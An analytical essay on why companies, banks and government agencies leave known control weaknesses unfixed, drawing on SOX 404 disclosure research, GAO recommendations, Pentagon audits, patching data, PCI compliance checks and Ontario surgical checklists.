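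Some companies seem to leave weaknesses unreported deliberately. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise money from outside, or if they paid their auditor large fees for work other than the audit. They were more likely to report one after a change of auditor or management, perhaps because newcomers can blame their predecessors. But auditors also miss weaknesses. Using the PCAOB's confidential inspection data, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka found in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?* that an important reason was auditors' failure to identify which controls they needed to evaluate. They suggested more tentatively that the underlying causes were auditors' incentives and competence.

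Companies often disclose a weakness only after an error has exposed it. Treasury & Risk (2007) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's looked at about 3,600 of its corporate clients that reported in 2006. Seventy-two had disclosed material weaknesses, and 92 per cent of those had already restated their accounts or had to make a material correction during the audit. Studies of repair therefore largely follow companies whose weaknesses had already caused visible errors, which presumably gave them more reason than most to fix the fault.

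The 32.4 per cent can't simply be combined with the repair rates to estimate how many weaknesses companies fix overall. Rice and Weber's sample contains only companies whose weaknesses led to an error large enough to need correcting, and studies of reported weaknesses leave out those that companies repaired before the year ended.

Repair rates can also look better than they are, because a company that stops reporting a weakness looks the same as one that has fixed it. Rice and Weber found that larger companies were less likely to report the weaknesses they had, so non-disclosure may partly explain why larger companies seem better at fixing them. It may also explain part of the early improvement under section 404. According to Audit Analytics, auditors found ineffective controls at 15.8 per cent of the companies they tested in 2004 and 4 per cent in 2009, but over the same years companies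 became less likely to report a weakness that was distorting their accounts.

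## Unfixed weaknesses in banks, government and computer security

Large banks and federal agencies also leave known weaknesses open for years, even though outsiders tell them in writing what to fix. They have more money and staff than the companies behind most adverse reports on company accounts, which are small and short of accountants. Computer security offers evidence that accounting can't, because software can check thousands of machines for a known flaw, and assessors go back to companies that have already passed.

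### Banks

American bank supervisors send banks written findings that describe weaknesses and require the banks to fix them. The findings are confidential, so investors and depositors can't react to them as they might to a published material weakness, and any pressure to fix the problems has to come from the supervisor.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The Federal Reserve (2023) put the bank's directors and managers first among the causes of the failure. It also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew, and had not done enough about the ones they did identify.

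The number of open findings depends on both how many arrive each year and how long each stays open, so the 31 findings alone don't show how slow the bank was to fix them. A bank that receives 31 a year and takes a year to fix each will have about as many open as one that receives ten a year and takes three years. Silicon Valley Bank was growing fast, so it may have had many new findings as well as old ones.

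The delay by Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors is clearer. They began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed the following March, according to GAO findings reported in News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the failure. He partly blamed a change in supervisory policy that began under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, and said it had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called such conclusions the review's most interesting but also its most nebulous. Barr was also judging his predecessor's policy. And a policy change at the Federal Reserve can't explain why supervisors in New York were slow to press Signature Bank, which failed the same week,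 because that bank's main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

This counts against the view that outside checks keep controls in place. An outsider with legal power over the bank had found and documented the weaknesses without relying on managers to admit them, but no consequence followed.

In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Citigroup's main bank $400 million. It and the Federal Reserve also ordered Citigroup to repair its risk management, data and internal controls. In July 2024 the two regulators fined Citigroup about $136 million more because the repairs were taking too long. Citigroup is one of the largest banks in the world, so it could presumably afford the work, and it had good reason to avoid another fine. Its slow progress suggests that some repairs take years even under pressure,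 especially when they involve data from many old computer systems. The pressure may still have helped, since nobody knows how much Citigroup would have repaired without it.

Counts of findings will also soon be harder to compare over time, because regulators are moving toward a narrower definition of a finding, which would reduce the number of open findings even if banks fixed nothing. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office and the FDIC proposed to reserve formal findings mainly for problems that could materially harm a bank's finances or that break the law. The next month, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Supporters argue that examiners had spent too much effort on paperwork and too little on dangers like those that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) partly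 supports this argument, since it recommended guidance requiring supervisors of large banks to assess forward-looking risks and relevant financial indicators.

### Government recommendations

The GAO can recommend repairs to federal agencies but can't order them. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for the 2025 financial year says agencies had carried out 77 per cent of past recommendations, against a target of 80 per cent. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 70 per cent reported for 2024, because the GAO now gives agencies five years instead of four. It made the change because the problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies. Under the four-year measure, the rate had stayed between 75 and 77 per cent from 2020 to 2023.

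The change shows how much agencies do in a fifth year. The four-year rate for 2024 and the five-year rate for 2025 should describe the same group, because both cover recommendations made in 2020. Agencies had carried out 70 per cent of these recommendations after four years and 77 per cent after five. In the fifth year, they therefore carried out 7 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or 23 per cent of the recommendations still open. To reach 70 per cent in four years, they must have carried out an average of 26 per cent of the open recommendations each year. Agencies were carrying out old recommendations almost as fast as newer ones, which doesn't suggest that they had given up on the old ones.

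The GAO chooses what to recommend and decides when an agency has done it, though it asks for documentary evidence. Its recommendations cover much more than controls, but some resemble the control weaknesses that companies report, and one shows how long even a simple repair can take. In 2020 the GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide to a disaster grant programme did not tell people where or how to report suspected fraud. The agency had committed more than $10 billion through the programme after the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017. The agency issued a guide containing this information in January 2025. Adding instructions to a document costs very little, so a shortage of money or a sensible weighing of costs can't easily explain a delay of more than four years. The repair probably had no urgent deadline and no official whose job depended on it.

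The Small Business Administration made a much larger repair sooner. The GAO reported in 2021 that the agency lacked adequate controls against fraud in its pandemic loans. The agency then added automated screening and checked applications against tax records and warnings from its other programmes. By July 2025 the GAO credited the stronger oversight with saving $16.6 billion by turning away ineligible or fraudulent applicants. The GAO counts such savings towards its own targets, so its estimate may be high, but even a far smaller sum would have justified the work.

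Agencies differ widely in how many of the GAO's recommendations they carry out. The Department of Veterans Affairs has carried out 88 per cent, TechTarget reports, including nine of 13 on privacy and cybersecurity that it received as recently as September 2025. The office of the Director of National Intelligence had carried out 76 of the 139 it received between July 2011 and September 2026, or 55 per cent, according to GAO's *Director of National Intelligence*. That total includes recent recommendations that the office has had little time to act on, so part of the gap may come from how each rate is calculated.

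The GAO has classed cybersecurity as a high risk across the government since 1997. By December 2022 agencies had not carried out 190 of the 335 public recommendations on cybersecurity strategy that the GAO had made since 2010, according to SecurityWeek's *Majority of GAO's Cybersecurity Recommendations Not Implemented by Federal Agencies*. This 57 per cent can't be compared directly with the 23 per cent of all recommendations still open after five years, because some of the 335 were new.

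A rough calculation can allow for this. If the GAO had made the same number of recommendations each year for 12 years, and agencies had dealt with 26 per cent of those still open each year, about 27 per cent would have been open at the end. For 57 per cent to be open, agencies would have to have dealt with only about 10 per cent a year. Cybersecurity recommendations therefore seem to take longer than others, unless the GAO made an unusually large share of them in the last few years.

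A backlog can also stay the same size while an agency fixes problems. In May 2025, the Department of Homeland Security had 39 priority recommendations, the ones the GAO most wants the department's leaders to address. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the department had carried out five and the GAO had withdrawn two as no longer valid. The GAO then added seven, bringing the total back to 39.

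Agencies can leave a weakness unfixed even under a binding order to fix it. In January 2026 the State Department had 95 open recommendations on information technology and cybersecurity, according to GAO (2026). One was that the department meet all the requirements the White House budget office had already imposed for logging events on its computers. Without those logs, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what an intruder did.

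### The Defense Department's audits

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has outside checks like those on a public company. Auditors examine its accounts every year, it publishes its material weaknesses, and Congress questions its officials about them. It still failed its audit in November 2026, for the ninth year in a row, according to *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances* (Stone, 2026).

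DoD's *Agency Financial Report* for 2025 lists 28 material weaknesses at the start of the year and 26 at the end. If none of the 26 was new, at least 93 per cent of the original weaknesses persisted. The other two may not both have been fixed, because federal agencies can also remove a weakness from such a list by merging it with another or reassessing it.

Another remaining weakness is that the Defense Department left a worldwide pool of F-35 spare parts out of its accounts. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that auditors could not work out the size of the error because the department had no reliable data on which parts existed or what they were worth. In such cases the department has to build the records before it can repair the control over them. Problems like this lead auditors to issue a disclaimer of opinion, which means that they lack enough evidence to judge the accounts. Mansfield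 (2026) told Congress that the inspector general's office had issued another disclaimer for 2025.

The department's size must account for part of the delay. More than 1,600 auditors worked on the 2025 audit, which also drew on separate accounts from 22 parts of the department, according to its inspector general's office, DoW OIG (2026). The department also faces weaker consequences than a company would, because it has no shareholders who could sell their shares or lenders who could raise its interest rate, and Congress can hardly stop paying for national defence because of a failed audit.

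The Pentagon has made some progress on its audits. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026) reports that clean opinions will cover more than 56 per cent of the department's assets and 90 per cent of its liabilities. Those figures include some opinions not due until January and February 2027. An official said that most of the department's units had passed for the first time. From now on, the share of assets is a better measure than the share of units that pass, because the department is combining 25 sets of accounts into eight, which changes what counts as a unit.

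The department's chief financial officer credits a single strategy and central oversight, which make someone responsible for the whole problem. That is plausible, but the department also brought in more than 300 contract auditors and new AI tools, and hired an independent accounting firm for the department-wide audit. The department's results can't show which of these changes helped.

### How quickly organisations patch known flaws

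When somebody finds a security flaw in software, its maker usually issues a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch. This is much simpler than most repairs in banking or defence, because someone else has already designed the fix.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its Binding Operational Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set deadline, normally two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. Private companies can use the list, but the directive doesn't bind them.

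Verizon, the American telecommunications company, includes patching rates for these listed flaws in its yearly report on data breaches. In the 2026 edition, more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, CyberScoop reports. The median time to patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

These two figures must count different things, because half of all flaws could not have been fixed within 43 days if organisations had fixed only 26 per cent of them. Verizon measures the 43-day median "by detection", which probably means that it counts each copy of a flaw found on a machine. If a company has the same flaw on 100 laptops and patches 95 of them within six weeks, it has removed 95 per cent of the copies but hasn't fully fixed the flaw, and an attacker may need only one of the other five laptops. The median may also leave out copies that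 nobody ever patched. Either way, the 26 per cent doesn't mean that organisations ignored three quarters of the warnings.

The fall from 38 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate the decline in effort. CyberScoop reports that the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch jumped from 11. An organisation that fully fixed 38 per cent of 11 flaws fixed about four. If the number had risen to 16 and it had still fixed about four, its rate would have dropped to about 26 per cent with no loss of effort. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) compares the same pattern to a treadmill that keeps speeding up. Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion anonymised patching records. It sells tools for finding flaws, so it benefits when customers worry about falling behind. Even so, a rise in workload explains a sudden drop better than a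 sudden loss of interest in security does.

The workload may have grown further since these data were collected. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that they predate the recent surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws. It also reports that exploiting flaws has become the main way attackers get in. The danger of leaving a listed flaw open is therefore not remote, and neglect or overload is a better explanation for organisations that do so than a careful decision to save money.

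Whether the federal deadline speeds up patching is harder to establish. A median of 43 days is about three times the two weeks that the directive normally allowed for recent flaws, so a typical organisation in Verizon's data would have missed the deadline. But an average across 13,000 organisations can't show how much faster the agencies bound by the directive are, or whether they were already faster before 2021. A fair comparison would follow the same flaws on similar systems at agencies and companies, before and after CISA added each flaw to the list. The warning is responsible if both groups speed up when a flaw is listed, and the deadline is responsible if only the agencies do and their patching clusters just before the due date.

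### Payment-card security after certification

Businesses that take card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a set of 12 broad requirements for protecting card data. Many undergo a yearly assessment. Verizon's assessors also check organisations between formal assessments, and the company has published the share that still had every control in place. Of the figures here, these come closest to measuring how often a control lapses after an outsider has approved it.

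Violino (2015) reports that only 29 per cent of organisations were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. Later editions give the share that passed the interim check each year.

| Year of check | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.3% |

The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from Information Security Buzz. The 2017 figure is derived from a statement by PCI SSC, the standard's governing body, that 47.5 per cent had failed to maintain all their controls. American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* gives the 2018 rate, and Security Management's *Payment Problems* notes that the rate fell in 2019 for the third time in a row. The 2020 figure is from Verizon's own count, in which 75 of 173 organisations passed.

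In most years, about half or more of the organisations failed a check between formal assessments. But one missing control was enough to fail, and Verizon examined 448 controls at each of those 173 organisations, or 77,504 in all. If every control had a 99.8 per cent chance of being in place, independently of the others, only 41 per cent of organisations would have all 448. The pass rate fell from 55 to 28 per cent between 2016 and 2019, and on the same assumption, a fall in that chance from 99.87 to 99.72 per cent would be enough to explain it. Real lapses probably cluster in badly run organisations, so these aren't estimates of how many controls lapsed, but a small change in how often controls are in place can cause a large swing in the pass rate.

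Verizon also examined different organisations from year to year, and the share from the Asia-Pacific region rose significantly in its combined data for 2019 and 2020. The 2020 recovery may therefore partly reflect a change in who took part. A failed interim check doesn't always mean that a control lapsed. The previous assessor may have missed the fault, or the organisation may have added a system that its old controls didn't cover.

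Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* attributes the low rate in 2019 to a lack of long-term thinking, made worse by companies' difficulty retaining qualified security managers. This fits the capability trap, in which upkeep suffers because its benefits come later. The retention problem also suggests that a control needs a lasting owner, since a new manager may not know which of the 448 controls depended on a predecessor's weekly routine. But Verizon sells security services, and it offers this explanation without comparing companies that kept their managers with companies that lost them.

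These lapses may make breaches more likely. None of the organisations whose card-data breaches Verizon had investigated by 2017 was fully compliant at the time of the breach, but around half of the organisations that had not been breached would not have been fully compliant either. Stronger evidence is that the breached organisations did worse than others on ten of the 12 requirements.

### Comparing the four fields

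| Field | Measure | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Open supervisory findings at Silicon Valley Bank | 31, about three times its peers | March 2023 |
| Government | GAO recommendations carried out within five years | 77% | 2025 financial year |
| Government | GAO recommendations on cybersecurity strategy carried out | 43% | 2010 to December 2022 |
| Government | Defense Department material weaknesses remaining at the end of the year | 26 of 28 | 2025 financial year |
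| Computer security | Known exploited flaws fully fixed | 26% | 2025 |
| Payment cards | Organisations with every control in place at an interim check | 43.3% | 2020 |

The rates in this table can't be used to rank the fields. Federal agencies seem to do three times as well as organisations that patch software, but agencies had five years, and a single unpatched laptop can keep a flaw from counting as fixed. Agencies are also much slower. They carry out 26 per cent of the GAO's remaining recommendations each year, so they take about 2.3 years to complete half, while organisations patch a typical flaw in 43 days, roughly 20 times as fast. Even if that median leaves out many copies that nobody patched, a gap this large must partly reflect a real difference in behaviour. A patch arrives ready-made, software can install it on many machines at once, and a scan shows which machines it missed, whereas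 a recommendation to an agency may require new staff, new rules and another department's agreement.

Automation therefore seems to help most by speeding up repairs. It helps less with the last few machines, which may be switched off, too old for the patch or too important to restart, because someone has to decide what to do about each. It also doesn't reduce the number of new flaws, which can grow faster than the number of staff who deal with them.

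The evidence on deadlines is weaker. Citigroup was slow to carry out the orders against it despite heavy fines, and the State Department had not met all its logging requirements, but both involved large and complicated repairs. A deadline is more likely to help with a small repair that nobody has got round to, like adding the missing instructions to the disaster-grant guide. The agency needed only someone with the authority to change the document and a reason to do it soon.

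## What disclosure and outside audit changed

The disaster-grant guide stayed uncorrected for more than four years after the GAO pointed out the fault, so an outside check doesn't guarantee a repair. Researchers need to compare similar organisations under different rules, or the same organisations before and after a rule change, to find out whether outside checks usually help. American rules on company accounts allow several such comparisons. Larger companies have needed both a management assessment and an auditor attestation since 2004, while the smallest have needed the assessment since 2007 but never the attestation.

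### Who brings weaknesses to light

*Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits* (Kinney and Shepardson, 2011) used this staggered introduction to compare small companies between 2003 and 2008. Far more companies disclosed material weaknesses when an auditor first tested their controls. But disclosure rose by a similar amount at companies exempt from the audit when their managers first had to publish an assessment. Audit fees more than doubled with the first control audits and then stayed high.

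Managers at the exempt companies had been signing quarterly certificates under section 302 for years and could have reported the same weaknesses then. The new duty required them to assess the controls against a standard and publish their conclusions, which seems to have been enough to reveal many weaknesses. Companies still report many weaknesses in their first assessments. Audit Analytics found that 55.2 per cent of first-time management reports for 2021 were adverse, although that year's first-time reporters included many shell companies with the same accounting error.

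### Weaknesses that exempt companies did not report

A rise in disclosure doesn't show how many weaknesses remain hidden. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) tried to estimate that number for companies exempt from auditor attestation between 2007 and 2014. Their sample had 5,302 such companies, according to freewritings.law.

The SEC describes the method in a 2020 rule. Ge and her co-authors used characteristics associated with ineffective controls to predict how many companies exempt from auditor attestation had ineffective controls. They compared this with what the companies disclosed and estimated that 9.3 per cent had wrongly reported effective controls. They then checked how many suspected misreporters began to disclose weaknesses after outgrowing the exemption, when an auditor had to test their controls. From this they estimated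 that attestation would have corrected 38.1 per cent of the false reports, lowering the rate from 9.3 to 5.8 per cent and leaving about three in five uncorrected.

The researchers also put a value on the exemption's effects over the eight years.

| Effect of the exemption | Total | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million | Growth in fees at exempt companies compared with others |
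| Lower operating performance | $719 million | Suspected misreporters compared with exempt companies that disclosed and repaired a weakness |
| Delayed fall in market value | $935 million | Later share returns of suspected misreporters |

Both cost figures depend on the model having correctly identified companies with weak controls. A company can share every characteristic of those companies and still have sound controls, in which case its later losses have some other cause. The $719 million figure also depends on repairs having caused the better performance at companies that disclosed a weakness. Goh found that profitable companies were more likely to make repairs, so some of the companies that made them might have done better anyway.

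The $935 million shouldn't be added to the $719 million, because it is a different kind of cost. If a company hides a weakness, its shares stay overpriced until investors find out. People who buy in the meantime lose money to the people who sell to them. This is unfair to the buyers and may send capital to the wrong companies, but it doesn't destroy $935 million of wealth.

The estimated saving is probably too low because it covers only audit fees. In 2020 the SEC estimated that a low-revenue company exempted from attestation would save an average of $110,000 a year in audit fees and another $100,000 in staff time and other costs. If the same ratio held for the companies in the study, they saved about $740 million, slightly more than the $719 million loss. Audits would have prevented only part of that loss if the figure includes companies whose weaknesses an auditor would have missed.

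The totals therefore don't settle whether the exemption was worthwhile, but they show more clearly who gained and who lost. Ge and colleagues point out that shareholders in every exempt company shared the saving, while the costs fell on shareholders in the few that misreported. The $388 million saving comes to about $73,000 per exempt company. Summaries differ on whether the 9.3 per cent that misreported is a share of all exempt companies or only of those that reported effective controls, so the number of misreporters could be anywhere from roughly 300 to 500. The $719 million loss therefore averages between $1.5 million and $2.4 million for each of them.

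### Whether audited companies make more repairs

Audited companies fix far more of the weaknesses they disclose than companies exempt from the audit do. In research that the SEC cites, 64 of 83 larger companies (77 per cent) that disclosed a material weakness in 2008 reported none in 2009, compared with 49 of 160 exempt companies (31 per cent). The SEC's own figures for 2018 show a similar gap.

| | Smallest companies (exempt from attestation) | Mid-sized companies | Largest companies |
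|---|---|---|---|
| Management reported ineffective controls in 2018 | 40.3% | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| Of these, also ineffective in 2017 | 70.4% | 39.2% | 36.4% |
| Of these, ineffective four years running | 39.9% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| Material restatements per year, 2014–2017 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the drop in persistence comes between the smallest and the mid-sized companies, where the audit requirement begins. Mid-sized and large companies, which mostly need an audit, are much closer together. Larger companies have more money and more accountants, which must explain some of the difference, but if size explained all of it, persistence should fall steadily from one size group to the next. This isn't conclusive evidence that audits matter, because the smallest group includes companies with hardly any accounting staff, and adding a second accountant may make more difference than adding a fiftieth.

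Companies that outgrow the exemption provide a better comparison, because researchers can follow the same company under both rules. Ge and colleagues found that 62.5 per cent of companies that had reported weaknesses while exempt repaired them when they became subject to attestation. That is twice the one-year repair rate of exempt companies in the earlier comparison. However, a company usually loses its exemption because its shares have become more valuable, so it may also be able to afford staff it couldn't before.

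### What happened when the SEC removed the audit

If audits cause repairs, removing them should eventually make controls worse. In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue from the audits. It forecast that the share of affected companies with ineffective controls would gradually rise from about 9 to 24 per cent, and that another 3.5 per cent would wrongly report effective controls. It went ahead because most of the companies were losing money and could put the savings to better use, and because it thought investors would still have enough information.

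*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) compared companies below the revenue limit with companies just above it, before and after the change. It found no increase in reported material weaknesses, misstatements or abnormal accruals among the newly exempt companies. Few of them chose to pay for an audit of their controls.

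This is the strongest evidence against the outside-check view, which predicts that companies will let controls weaken once nobody tests them. But reported weaknesses are an unreliable measure here, because controls could have got worse while managers became less likely to notice or admit it, and the two changes would have offset each other. Misstatements don't depend on managers admitting weaknesses, but they often take years to emerge. The SEC had also expected controls to decline slowly, partly because an auditor who has already found a company's controls effective tends to keep testing some of them.

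An audit may also do more to get a control working than to keep it working. A company facing its first audit has to hire staff, document its procedures and separate duties, and most of that stays in place if the requirement later disappears. If so, companies would repair many controls when they first came under the rule but let few lapse in the first years after leaving it. But the companies that lost their exemption were also growing, and growth alone could produce the same pattern, so the 62.5 per cent repair rate is best treated as a generous estimate of what an audit achieves.

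### Whether the accounts became more reliable

Better controls should produce more accurate accounts. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that exempt companies generally restated their accounts at a higher rate than others between 2005 and 2011. The overall difference was probably small, since 62 per cent of the 4,536 companies that restated were exempt, and exempt companies made up about 61 per cent of all public companies in 2010. In 2011, SEC staff found a clearer gap among companies that had declared their controls effective. Restatements were 46 per cent more common among those whose controls had not been audited.

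Later figures are harder to interpret. Between 2014 and 2017, the smallest companies were over four times as likely as mid-sized ones to report ineffective controls, but no more likely to make a material restatement. One reason may be that many of them have little or no revenue, and revenue is a common source of accounting errors. Among companies with less than $100 million in revenue, the SEC found that those with audited controls restated less often. But research on companies with a market value below $150 million found that those with audited controls had more material misstatements from 2007 to 2013.

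Restatements include only the errors that somebody found. Audits can reduce the number of restatements by preventing errors or increase it by uncovering them, so a change in that number can't show by itself whether accounts have become more accurate.

The GAO studied the subject again in 2025, using a sample of 100 restatements. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 per cent) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59 per cent). A gap that size could easily arise by chance in so few cases, and the GAO warns against generalising from the sample.

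Auditors also gave little warning of errors. In 2010 they had reported a material weakness in only 4 per cent of the audited accounts that companies later restated, according to research cited by the SEC. By 2013, after the PCAOB had begun to inspect this part of auditors' work more closely, the figure was 9 per cent. The 34 per cent that the GAO reports comes from other research, which used a different sample of restatements. None of these estimates counts the errors that auditors prevented by making companies fix a control.

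The costs are easier to see than the benefits. Near the $75 million threshold, companies with an attestation spent about 25 per cent more on general overheads, on top of their higher audit fees, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The weaknesses they disclosed were no better at predicting restatements than those disclosed by companies without one. The GAO concluded in 2013 that compliance costs had fallen since 2004, but its cost data ended in 2011, just as the extra cost near the threshold was rising again. An audit committee member told the GAO in 2025 that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that audit fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials replied that the auditing standard hadn't changed since 2007.

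Coates and Srinivasan reviewed the first ten years of research on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concluded that it had hardly changed the minds of researchers who thought the Act had a large net benefit or those who thought it did great harm. The Act's full effects were far harder to measure than its direct costs, and perhaps impossible to measure precisely. They wrote that informed observers thought the benefits at least roughly equaled the costs. Later research has not resolved the question of net benefit either, but it gives a better answer to the narrower question of which companies repair their controls.

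### When disclosure becomes routine

In January 2019, four companies settled SEC charges that they had failed to maintain effective controls. Audit Analytics reports that they included the steelmaker Grupo Simec, the dairy company Lifeway Foods and the mobile software company Digital Turbine. The companies had disclosed their material weaknesses for seven to ten years in a row, but the duty to maintain effective controls is separate from the duty to disclose that they don't work.

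The companies had disclosed the problem to investors for most of a decade and still had not fixed it. This may be partly because investors expect weak controls at certain companies. Research cited by the SEC found that a company's cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding its shares, rose by about 1.25 percentage points when it first disclosed a weakness that its characteristics had not suggested, compared with about 0.5 points at companies that already looked likely to have one. About 40 per cent of the smallest companies report ineffective controls every year, so investors learn little from another such report.

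For a company worth $50 million, an extra half a percentage point means shareholders want another $250,000 a year in returns. But this affects the company mainly when it sells new shares, so managers who don't plan to sell any can ignore it.

The fines were an even weaker incentive. About 16 per cent of the smallest companies in 2018 had reported ineffective controls for four years running. If there were 3,000 of these small companies in total, about 480 had done so. The SEC fined four companies, and the highest fine was $200,000. A company that put its chance of a fine at 4 in 480, and assumed it would pay the highest amount, would face an expected penalty of less than $1,700.

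The SEC suggested in 2020 that the cases might deter others, but the later figures show little sign of this. Ideagen found that the share of the smallest companies with ineffective controls in 2025 was only three percentage points below the SEC's figure for 2018, and that repeat filers accounted for a record share of adverse management reports. The comparison with 2018 is rough because the 2020 exemption changed which companies belong to the smallest group, but a strong deterrent should have produced a larger improvement.

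### Surgical checklists in Ontario

With the surgical safety checklist, hospitals reported that a control was working, rather than that it was broken. The surgical team goes through this short list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. It covers points such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist in a pilot.

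From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical safety checklist, and they reported near-total compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. Complications barely changed, at 3.86 per cent before and 3.82 per cent after.

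In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used the checklist. Ontario had told hospitals to adopt it without making sure they trained their staff, and a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is already operating. The second signatory who signs blank forms creates the same problem, and a compliance rate based on the paperwork would not detect it.

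Another reply is that the study was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to a rise of 3 per cent. With more than 106,000 operations in the second period, a 20 per cent fall would mean roughly 150 fewer deaths in three months. Three months may also be too short for teams to learn a new routine. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate than the pilot hospitals, so they may already have been following most of the steps on the checklist.

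Urbach and colleagues used hospital records and did not observe operations, so their study can't show whether teams used the checklist carelessly or used it well with little benefit. Ontario could have found out by sending observers to a sample of operations. Without observers, patients could learn from the published compliance rates only which hospitals had filled in the form.

### The rules at the end of 2026

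The SEC's May 2026 proposal would keep the disclosure requirement but remove most of the outside testing. Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026) notes that a company would need an auditor's attestation only if it had at least $2 billion in publicly held shares two years in a row, so a brief rise in its share price would not bring it under the rule. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* points out that every public company would still have to publish a management assessment.

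Most companies that would be exempt from attestation under the proposal are already exempt. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports that about 6,000 public companies file on domestic forms, so exempting another 1,596 would raise the exempt share from roughly 54 to 81 per cent.

The SEC argues that lower compliance costs would encourage more companies to go public and stay public, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026). The evidence for this is thin. In 2020 the SEC itself said research was inconclusive on whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act drives companies away from public markets. In 2011 its staff had found no evidence that changing section 404(b) would produce more new listings, as Claims Journal reported. They also found no specific evidence that the savings would justify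 the loss of protection for investors in the mid-sized companies they studied.

Supporters have a better argument in the 2020 exemption, since McCallen and colleagues found no damage from it. But that exemption covered companies with little revenue and often simple accounts. The proposed one would include much bigger businesses, whose errors could cost investors more. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, opposed the 2020 exemption, arguing that managers assess their controls less rigorously when they know no auditor will challenge them. Georgiev objects that Congress meant relief for young companies to be temporary, whereas the proposal would make it the permanent default for companies that stay below the limit. He also questions whether the SEC has the legal authority to exempt so many companies.

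As a rough guide, the SEC's 2020 forecast implies that about 240 more of the 1,596 companies (15 per cent) would have a material weakness and about 56 more (3.5 per cent) would misreport. McCallen's results suggest that the early effect could be close to zero. The effect will most likely fall between the two. The newly exempt companies are larger than those in the 2020 forecast and can better afford to maintain their controls, but some will have less reason to.

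Public comments on the SEC's proposal were due by 20 July. Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026) said the changes could affect companies from 2027 if the SEC adopted them before the end of the year. The SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026), the public file on the proposal, lists a meeting between officials and an outside group as late as 9 November. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by early December.

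In a similar relaxation, the New York Stock Exchange has proposed giving newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit function. The Institute of Internal Auditors has asked the SEC to reject the proposal (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). If the SEC approved both proposals, a company could spend its first five years on the exchange with neither internal auditors nor an outside opinion on its controls.

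Investors can now see from a box on a company's annual report form whether its controls have been audited. In 2013 the GAO recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose this explicitly, and the SEC replied that investors could already work it out. The form has had the box since April 2020, almost seven years after the recommendation.

Britain now asks companies to disclose more about their controls but doesn't require outside testing. The UK Corporate Governance Code asks the boards of listed companies to declare each year whether their material controls were effective at the balance-sheet date, describe any that were not, and say what they have done or plan to do about them. This applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so most of the first declarations will appear in 2027. A company may depart from the Code if it explains why.

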